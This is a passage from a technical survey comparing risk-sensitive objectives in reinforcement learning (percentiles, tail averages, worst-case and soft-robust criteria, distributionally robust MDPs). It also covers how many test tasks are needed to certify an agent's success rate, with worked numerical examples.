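If policy A lost a million instead of 100 in its bad case, its percentile would still be 10. The percentile would reflect this loss at a guarantee level above 95%, but at any level below 100% it could still miss a rarer one. At every level, the tail average depends on the size of the loss.

Percentiles can also mislead a designer who adds up separate guarantees. Suppose each of two independent machines loses 100 with probability 8% and otherwise breaks even. Each has a 90% guarantee of 0, but at least one of them fails with probability 15.4%, so the 90% guarantee for the pair is −100. This violates subadditivity, which requires the risk of a combined portfolio to be no larger than the sum of its parts' risks (Chen and Bowling, 2012, *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*). The tail average satisfies subadditivity, at −80 for each machine and −106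 for the pair.

The tail average can also be defined as the lowest mean that an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities of the cases, without multiplying any of them by more than 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the adversary can raise the probability of A's bad case from 5% to 50%, which gives a mean of 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10 = −45. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) uses this definition to study how the tail average behaves over time.

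So the tail average is a safe estimate of the mean even if the designer has underestimated the probability of some cases by up to a factor of ten. Such an error can make the percentile much too high. For example, if the true probability of A's bad case is 15% instead of 5%, A's 90% guarantee falls from 10 to −100.

### Doing without probabilities

The worst-case objective requires only a list of the possible cases. Policy B gives at least 8 however likely each case is, and the designer can establish this without a prior, posterior or random sample of tasks. This guarantee is appropriate when an opponent sees the policy and then picks the case, or when even one large loss would be unacceptable.

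The difficulty is then in choosing which cases to list. If the designer forgets A's bad case, A has a worst result of 10 and beats B. If the list includes an impossible case, the comparison between C and D fails. Chen and Bowling add that worst-case policies are often too cautious because they are chosen without regard to how likely the worst parameters are. When the designer has a distribution over models, they consider worst-case analysis nonsensical unless the distribution has bounded support, meaning that it rules out everything beyond some range. Even then, the distribution offers nothing that a plain set of possible models would not.

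### From a tail average to a guarantee

A good tail average implies a good percentile. Let Q_u be the percentile at tail share u. The tail average is the mean of the percentiles in the tail, a definition that Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use to train agents. Since Q_u never falls as u rises,

tail average = (1/ε) · ∫ Q_u du, for u from 0 to ε, ≤ Q_ε.

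If the tail average is at least y, then Q_ε is at least y, so the policy reaches y with probability at least 1 − ε.

For a target of zero, if the tail average is at least 0, a return strictly below 0 has probability at most ε. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025), a paper on four-legged robots, gives this bound for returns of 0 or less. That is slightly too strong, because a policy that always returns exactly 0 has a tail average of 0 but is certain to return 0 or less.

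Tangri and Calliess use an even more cautious bound, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, or Cantelli's inequality. At the 90% level, this bound is the mean minus three standard deviations.

| Target certified at 90% | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| By the mean and standard deviation | −67.4 | 8.3 |
| By the tail average | −45 | 8.5 |
| By the percentile itself | 10 | 9 |

For B, the three numbers are close. For A, the tail average gives a guarantee of only −45, when the true guarantee is 10. If the value in the bad case were −1,000,000, the tail average would give a guarantee of only about −500,000. A designer who requires a tail average of at least 0 will therefore reject some policies that meet the target of 0 often enough.

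Tangri and Calliess accept this loss to gain stability. With a tail share of 1% and 100 runs, an estimated tail average depends on a single run, whereas the mean and standard deviation use all of them. In their tests, only their method reliably kept the probability of excessive cost below the limit during training in all three benchmark environments.

If the results follow a normal distribution, the tail average at the 90% level lies about 1.75 standard deviations below the mean, as does the percentile at a guarantee level of 96%. Choosing between the two objectives then only means choosing a guarantee level. The choice of objective matters when a few results are far worse than the rest.

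### The soft-robust criticism

Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, raise three objections to the percentile over models. First, the percentile ignores the mean, even when several policies have the same percentile, so the chosen policy can be needlessly pessimistic. Second, it ignores how bad the results below it are, so the policy can be far too optimistic when the tails are heavy. Third, it is not convex, which makes it hard to optimise without overly cautious ambiguity sets.

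The objection about the mean applies just as much to the other two objectives. Suppose one policy gives 9 in all twenty cases, and another gives 9 in ten cases and 50 in the rest. Both have a percentile of 9, but they also have a tail average of 9 and a worst case of 9. Lobo and colleagues therefore do not simply replace the percentile with the tail average. They maximise a mixture of two summaries of the policy's expected return,

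(1 − λ) · (mean over models) + λ · (tail average over models),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5 and a 90% level, policy A scores −20.25 and policy B scores 8.73.

The mixture also amounts to planning against an adversary who changes the models' probabilities. At these settings, the adversary can multiply each model's probability by no less than 0.5 and no more than 5.5, so the good models always keep some weight.

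The problem is still computationally hard with this remedy. Lobo and colleagues prove that finding the best policy for the mixture is NP-hard, and that the best policy may have to randomise. They give an exact method, a mixed-integer program for deterministic policies in small problems, and an approximate method that can handle larger ones.

Their main experiment has a farmer choose between five pest-control actions each season. The designer sees 300 steps of data, fits a model of how the pests multiply, and draws 100 models from the posterior. The guarantee level is 70% and λ is 0.5. The policy for the average model had the highest mean return but a significant probability of losing more than $5,000. A robust policy that aimed at the percentile reduced this risk, but it lowered the mean and still left a fat tail of bad results. The exact soft-robust policy balanced the mean and the robust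 return better.

However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the objectives. The robust policy maximised a loose lower bound on the percentile, using a large ambiguity set, while an exact search produced the soft-robust policy. The policies were also scored on the two quantities that the soft-robust objective combines.

In the smaller experiments, the soft-robust method had less of an advantage over a percentile method with tighter ambiguity sets. In an inventory problem and in RiverSwim, the two methods had similar means, although the soft-robust method could reach a better tail average. In RiverSwim it did so at λ = 0.75 rather than at λ = 1, where the tail average is the whole objective.

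In a simulation of chemotherapy decisions, raising λ improved the robust return on the models used for training, as it should, but this pattern did not fully carry over to new models from the same posterior. Lobo and colleagues attribute this to generalisation error. With only 50 sampled models, λ therefore does not control risk precisely.

Lobo and Petrik returned to the percentile in 2023, when they and their colleagues published the percentile update. The update avoids ambiguity sets, which partly addresses the objection about computation, but it doesn't address the objection about the tail. An exact percentile method would still choose policy A in the first problem above.

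### Weights on every percentile

Chen and Bowling treat all of these objectives as members of one family. The designer chooses a weight w(u) for every tail share u between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises

∫ w(u) · Q_u du.

Equal weights give the mean. Putting all the weight on u = 0 gives the worst case, and putting it all on u = ε gives the percentile. The tail average has equal weights from 0 to ε and none above. The soft-robust mixture has a weight of 1 − λ everywhere, plus λ/ε where u is below ε.

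They then look for members of the family that an algorithm can optimise efficiently. Their main construction, called k-of-N, starts from a sampling procedure:

1. Draw N models at random.
2. Evaluate the policy on each of them and keep the k models on which it does worst.
3. Pick one of these k models at random. The score is the policy's expected return in that model, averaged over many repetitions of the whole procedure.

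With 1-of-1 this is the mean. As N grows while k stays at 1, the score approaches the worst case. If both grow and the ratio k/N stays at ε, it approaches the tail average. The weight at tail share u is

w(u) = (N/k) · Pr(fewer than k of the other N − 1 models are worse),

which falls steadily as u rises. Both 1-of-5 and 10-of-50 aim at the worst fifth of models, but 1-of-5 puts only 67% of its weight there, compared with 89% for 10-of-50.

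To find the best policy, Chen and Bowling turn the procedure into a two-player game. Chance draws the N models, an adversary picks the k worst for the agent, and the agent acts without knowing which model it faces. They use an algorithm from research on poker. In each round it draws N new models, finds the k worst for the current policy, and picks one of them. It then records how much better each action would have done than the current policy, and shifts the policy towards the actions that have done best so far. The number of rounds needed does not depend on how many models the distribution contains.

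### Why falling weights help

Chen and Bowling prove that an objective can be approximated efficiently if its weights never increase with u and satisfy a mild smoothness condition. Any such set of weights is a mixture of tail averages with different tail shares, and k-of-N can approximate each of them.

The condition is needed because an adversary who wants to hurt the agent will always put the most weight on the agent's worst models. Falling weights require the same thing, so the problem is an ordinary game between two opponents. A single percentile would require the adversary to skip the worst models and put its weight on the next one up, which is not in its interest.

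Mixing two policies can lower the percentile guarantee. Suppose three models are equally likely and a policy may miss its target in one of them. One policy earns 10, 10 and 0 in the three models, and another earns 0, 10 and 10, so each guarantees 10. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between them, it earns 5, 10 and 5 on average and guarantees only 5. A search that improves a policy in small steps can therefore get stuck, because reaching a better policy may require passing through worse ones. By contrast, mixing can never push the tail average below the average of the two policies' tail averages. In this example, the tail average over the worst third is 0 for each policy and 5 for the mixture.

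When only the rewards are uncertain, this makes the tail average easy to maximise. With n equally likely sets of rewards r_m, and with x(s, a) as the expected discounted visits from Delage and Mannor's problem, the designer can

maximise b − (1/(εn)) · Σ c_m, subject to c_m ≥ b − Σ x(s, a) · r_m(s, a) and c_m ≥ 0,

together with the balance equations for x. Here c_m is the amount by which the return in model m falls short of b, and at the solution b is the percentile. This is a linear program, with no need to search for the best set of models to give up on, as the percentile requires.

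Uncertain transitions are harder to handle because the agent learns about the model as it acts, so the best policy may depend on the whole history. Chen and Bowling's method is then efficient only for a fixed, short horizon. With 9 states and 3 actions, there are 6,813 histories to consider for 3 decisions and 134 million for 6. This restriction makes their result consistent with Lobo and colleagues' proof of NP-hardness, which concerns runs without a time limit.

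Chen and Bowling show that falling weights are sufficient, but only conjecture that some form of the condition is necessary.

They tested k-of-N on a simplified diabetes problem of this size, in which a patient chooses an insulin dose at each of three meals and each model represents a different patient. The policy for the average patient did poorly across more than 10,000 simulated patients, and the 1-of-1 policy, which maximises the mean over patients, beat it almost everywhere. The 10-of-50 policy did slightly better than the 1-of-5 policy for the worst-off fifth of patients and worse for the rest. As in the relief-agency problem, much of the benefit came from planning for many models instead of one, without any risk aversion.

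Later researchers have used the procedure for other purposes. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023) uses it to choose a small set of test cases that remains accurate under unfavourable conditions. *Learning to Be Cautious* combines it with an ensemble of neural networks and applies the combination to tasks that range from one with an obvious safe action to a simple driving game in which caution requires planning several steps ahead.

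### Single runs reverse the advantage

For the total reward of a single run, the percentile is computationally easier to optimize than the tail average, because the recursion over tail shares finds the best policy for the percentile but can fail to find it for the tail average.

Godbout and Durand show that the problem with the tail average is not confined to one faulty algorithm. They construct an MDP in which no single policy that tracks its current tail share is optimal for every initial tail share. They therefore advise designers to train a separate policy for each level of risk.

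The standard method for learning the tail average from samples trains only on the worst share ε of runs. If these runs all have the same return, the update is zero and the agent learns nothing. This can happen in the met-or-missed problems above, where an agent that fails more than 10% of the time has only zero returns in its tail.

Luo and Delage address this by using percentiles to optimize the tail average. The tail average is the mean of the percentiles below ε, so they can write the same objective in two ways and train on a weighted sum of both. The percentile form has a recursion that lets the agent learn from every run. In their experiments, the combination needed much less data than the standard method. They restrict the agent to policies that depend only on the current state, which are simpler to learn but may not achieve the best possible tail average.

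## When a stated probability can be trusted

Percentiles and tail averages are only as accurate as the probabilities behind them. At the outcome level, those probabilities come from the transition model. Suppose a machine has to run for 30 days without breaking down, and a designer estimates a 0.35% chance of a breakdown each day. The estimated chance of success is then 0.9965³⁰, or about 90%. If the true daily chance of a breakdown is 0.7%, the chance of success is only about 81%.

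At a true breakdown rate of 0.7%, about 8% of 1,000-day records contain three breakdowns or fewer. A designer with such a record would underestimate the rate and calculate a success probability of at least 91%. Simulating more runs of the estimated model doesn't help, because every run uses the same wrong rate. The rate may also change as the machine ages. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* points out that planners often treat parameters as fixed when they change over time.

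### A guarantee from the wrong prior

Delage and Mannor's model-level guarantee allows for estimation errors, but its 90% probability is a degree of belief, which depends on the prior as well as the data.

Suppose a factory's machine designs have expected returns that vary around a mean of 8, with a standard deviation of 2. The designer has the standard deviation right but believes that the mean is 10. Each new design gets one trial, whose result x has a standard error of 2. The posterior mean is then halfway between 10 and x, the posterior standard deviation is √2, and the 90% guarantee is

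y = (10 + x)/2 − 1.28 · √2.

If the trial gives 8, for example, the designer promises 7.2. Across many designs, the true return is on average 1 below the posterior mean, with a standard deviation of √2 around that average. It therefore falls below the promised value in 28% of designs instead of 10%, a probability given by Φ(−1.28 + 1/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The guarantee fails less often with more data. It fails for 15% of designs with 16 trials of each, and for 12% with 100 trials. It fails much more often when the designer is confident in a mistaken prior. If the true returns and the designer's prior both had a standard deviation of 1, the designer would give the prior four times the weight of a single trial, and the guarantee would fail for 69% of designs.

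A factory with hundreds of designs can check whether its stated probabilities are accurate by counting how often past designs met their targets. This check doesn't work for someone who builds a single machine, because the machine can miss its target even if the stated probability of 90% was correct.

### Doing without the prior

The alternative is to treat the true model as fixed and the data as random. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) does this in an exercise on percentile guarantees, and Behzadian and colleagues do it in the version of their method that needs no prior. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) gives a guarantee of this type for MDPs whose states consist of several variables. With probability at least 1 − β over the data, the learned policy's value in every state of the true MDP is at least as high as the value computed in the robust calculation.

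A mistaken belief about typical machines does not invalidate such a guarantee, but the true model must have the assumed structure. The 90% is the method's success rate over many data sets, not the probability that this particular policy will meet its target.

Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, studies decisions that face random disturbances with an unknown distribution. The robust plan builds in a safety margin by guarding against an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution close enough to the observed one. For suitable measures of distance, the plan's predicted cost is, with high probability, an upper bound on its actual cost. Planning with the observed distribution alone lacks some of these finite-sample guarantees.

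### Planning for the worst distribution

A designer may know something about which parameters are likely, but not enough to write down a prior. In *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor (2010) let the designer specify a sequence of nested sets, each with a minimum probability of containing the true parameters. The agent maximises its expected return under the worst distribution over parameters that satisfies these minimums.

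Suppose a machine earns 10 on a day without a breakdown and nothing otherwise. The designer is at least 90% sure that the breakdown probability is between 0.05 and 0.15, and certain that it is between 0 and 0.4. The worst distribution that fits these beliefs puts 90% of its weight on 0.15 and 10% on 0.4, which averages 0.175, so the machine earns at least 8.25 a day on average. Ordinary robust planning would use 0.4, which gives 6 a day.

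A robust MDP with a single set of breakdown probabilities, from 0.045 to 0.175, gives the same answer. This set contains every weighted average of a value from the inner range (weight 0.9) and a value from the outer range (weight 0.1). Xu and Mannor prove that a reduction to a single set is possible in general, and that under mild conditions it makes the problem solvable in polynomial time.

According to Yu and Xu, the reduction requires the parameters of different states to be independent, which rules out a shared cause such as one bad batch of steel. Nested sets suit distributions with a single peak, but some distributions have two. If a machine came from either a good factory or a bad one, its breakdown probability might be near 0.05 or near 0.3 but almost never in between. Yu and Xu therefore allow non-overlapping sets and let the designer add information about means and variances. Both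 methods protect a mean return, not a percentile, and both still depend on the designer's "at least 90%" being true.

*Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* applies the same idea to the percentile itself. It assumes the transition probabilities are known exactly and the reward distribution only partly. The guarantee is the policy's mean minus some number of standard deviations, and that number grows as the designer assumes less. The table adds two weaker assumptions to the earlier comparison of a risky policy (mean 10, standard deviation 4) with a steady one (mean 8, standard deviation 1).

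| What the designer assumes | Standard deviations subtracted at 90% | Risky policy | Steady policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, exact mean and variance | 1.28 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Exact mean and variance, any shape | 3 | −2.0 | 5.0 |
| Exact mean, up to twice the estimated variance | 4.24 | −7.0 | 3.8 |
| The same, with a mean up to half a standard deviation off | 4.74 | −9.0 | 3.3 |

The 3 in the second row protects against one unusual distribution, in which the return is three standard deviations below the mean 10% of the time and a third of a standard deviation above it the rest of the time. If the real returns are roughly normal, the margin is more than twice what the designer needs.

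*Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* instead considers every reward distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance θ of a reference distribution. This distance measures how far, on average, probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For reference distributions such as the normal, with distance measured in standard deviations, the worst-case guarantee is equivalent to an ordinary guarantee at a stricter level.

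Allowing for even a very small distance θ from the reference distribution lowers the guaranteed return substantially. If the reference distribution is normal, the return guaranteed with 90% probability falls to the ordinary 95% limit at θ = 0.01 and to the 99% limit at θ = 0.06. A distance of 0.01 is enough because an adversary only has to move the 5% of returns just above the 95% limit, by an average of 0.2 standard deviations. For the risky policy, the guaranteed return drops from 4.9 to 3.4 at θ = 0.01 and to 0.7 at θ = 0.06.

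The paper's full "return-risk" model maximises a weighted average of the worst-case mean and the worst-case percentile. In tests on random MDPs and machine replacement, with 100 to 500 reward samples, it did at least as well as either part alone. This is not very surprising, because the model includes both parts as special cases and the researchers tuned its settings by cross-validation. For the percentile part, they tuned the risk level directly instead of choosing θ, which their equivalence permits. In practice, someone using this form of robustness asks for more than 90% and still has to decide how much more.

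### The mix of tasks

In a distribution of tasks, whoever chooses the tasks sets the probabilities. Suppose an agent scores 0 on one kind of task and 0.9 on all others. If the hard kind makes up 4% of the tasks, the 5th percentile is 0.9. If it makes up 6%, the 5th percentile drops to 0 and the mean only falls from 0.864 to 0.846, although the agent behaves the same way in both tests.

XLand's designers chose the mix of test games by hand, so the percentiles they reported describe that mix. Drawing tasks at random from the intended users' work would be better, but the mix in a random sample can still differ from the true mix by chance and change the percentiles. If 4% of all tasks are of a difficult kind on which the agent scores 0, a random sample of 100 tasks will include six or more of them about 21% of the time, and the measured 5th percentile will then be 0.

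A simple calculation shows how many tasks a guarantee needs. Suppose an agent can do at most 95% of all tasks. The probability that it succeeds on n independently drawn tasks is then at most 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for n = 58 and 4.8% for n = 59. So 59 tasks without a failure support the claim "at least 95% of tasks succeed" at 95% confidence. In general, a test without failures needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln p

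tasks, where p is the guarantee level and 1 − δ the confidence. Raising the confidence to 99% takes 90 tasks, but raising the guarantee level to 99% takes 299. Failures are expensive too: one failure raises the original requirement from 59 tasks to 93, and two raise it to 124.

Good agents often fail the test. An agent that can do 99% of tasks has only a 55% chance of completing 59 of them without a failure.

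Conformal prediction, a family of methods based on ranking past results, needs fewer tasks but gives a weaker guarantee. If 19 test tasks and one new task all come from the same source, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the lowest score. The new score is therefore at least as high as the lowest of the 19 with probability 95% or more. But this probability is an average over all possible test sets. For a particular set of 19 tasks, the true probability could be well below 95%. The larger sample of 59 limits that risk.

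### Succeeding once and succeeding reliably

If the agent attempts each of the 59 tasks once, the result supports a claim about single attempts at random tasks. It does not show whether the remaining failures come from a few tasks that the agent always fails or from occasional failures on every task.

Repeated attempts can reveal inconsistency that a single attempt misses. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and solved every family when they had several attempts. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants, their scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to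 92.4%.

A drop like this can happen without any especially hard questions. A model that answers every question correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. A model that always fails 3% of the questions and always solves the rest has the same single-try average, but repetition doesn't lower its score. The best models could solve every family at least some of the time, so their problem is inconsistency more than missing ability. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which suggests that errors are far from evenly spread.

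Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four attempts. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how often models fail on easy questions in general. The variants in a family are also closely related, so for a sample-size calculation, the 544 questions are closer to 136 independent tasks.

Each task's success rate must be measured over many runs. With too few, chance alone lowers the low percentiles of the measured rates, as with the 2,000 simulated robot levels. This noise increases the variance of the measured rates by the average of q(1 − q)/m across tasks, where q is a task's true success rate and m is the number of runs per task. If an agent's true success rate is 0.9 on every task, the measured 5th percentile over many tasks is 0.6 with five runs per task, 0.85 with 100 and 0.88 with 1,000.

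Choosing the policy that does best on the test tasks causes the opposite error, because it can overstate the policy's reliability. Suppose 20 policies each succeed on just under 95% of tasks, and their failures are unrelated. Each has almost a 5% chance of completing 59 test tasks without a failure, but the chance that at least one of them does so is about 63%. Testing the chosen policy on 59 fresh tasks solves the problem. Alternatively, all 20 policies can be tested on the same 117 tasks, and any policy that completes them without a failure can be certified.

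Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, train a policy on one set of sampled environments and calculate its guarantee on a separate set.

### A certificate for unseen tasks

PAC-Bayes methods give bounds on how well a learned policy will do beyond its data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the bound holds with high probability up to a stated error. These methods also use a "prior", which *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) explains is only a distribution chosen independently of the validation data. A poor prior makes the bound looser but not false, whereas the designer's mistaken belief about machines can make a stated probability false.

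The usual PAC-Bayes bounds apply to an expected loss, not a percentile. The basic version also assumes bounded losses and independent data, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that typical reinforcement learning violates both assumptions. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the dependence between successive steps by including in its bound the time the process takes to become nearly independent of its past. This change does not by itself cover a change of task.

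Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, bound the task-level percentile directly. Their method certifies a finished policy in four steps:

1. Draw n tasks at random and run the policy m times on each.
2. Replace each task's average score with a lower confidence bound that is too high with probability at most β.
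3. Count the tasks, k, whose lower bound is below the required score.
4. Find the smallest ε that solves the equation below for some whole number K from 0 to n − k.

Pr[Bin(n − k, 1 − β) ≥ K] − (1 − δ/(n + 1)) = Pr[Bin(n, ε) ≤ n − K]

Here Bin(n, q) is the number of successes in n independent trials with success probability q, and K is the number of lower bounds that have to be correct. With confidence 1 − δ, the policy then reaches the required score on at least a share 1 − ε of all tasks. If the task scores were known exactly and all were high enough, β and k would be 0 and K would be n. Without the division by n + 1, which accounts for trying different values of K, the equation would then become δ = (1 − ε)ⁿ, the rule that gave 59 tasks.

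In one experiment by Schnitzer and colleagues, an agent on a grid had to cross one of two slippery bridges. They used 200 tasks with 1,000 runs each, β = 0.0001 and 99% confidence. With these settings, the equation can certify at most about 93% of tasks, even if every lower bound meets the requirement. The simpler rule would certify 97.7%, but only if every task's score were known.

The lower bound on a policy's success rate for a task also depends on the number of runs. It is about 86% for 900 successes in 1,000 runs but only 66% for 45 successes in 50. An evaluation with few runs per task can therefore certify only a modest success rate, however many tasks it includes.

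They also certified policies for two simulated walking robots with varying mass and size, and for a navigation agent that receives its instructions as logical formulas. To check the certificates, they estimated the true share of tasks from 10 million runs per environment. The certified share was below this estimate in every environment and closest to it where the share was high.

The certificate applies to average performance on a new task, which suits a robot that will work in the same warehouse for months but not a patient who will be treated once. To guarantee performance on a single attempt at a new task, the evaluation can use only one run from each task, because further runs on the same task are not independent.

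The task-level certificate is valid only if the designer fixes the policy and the required score before the test, the tasks and runs are independent, and each run's score has known limits. Future tasks must also come from the same distribution as the test tasks. Schnitzer and colleagues leave changes in that distribution to future work. If such a change moves at most 3% of the probability from some tasks to others, a certified probability of 93% falls to 90% in the worst case. But the designer cannot determine from the test results how large the change will be.
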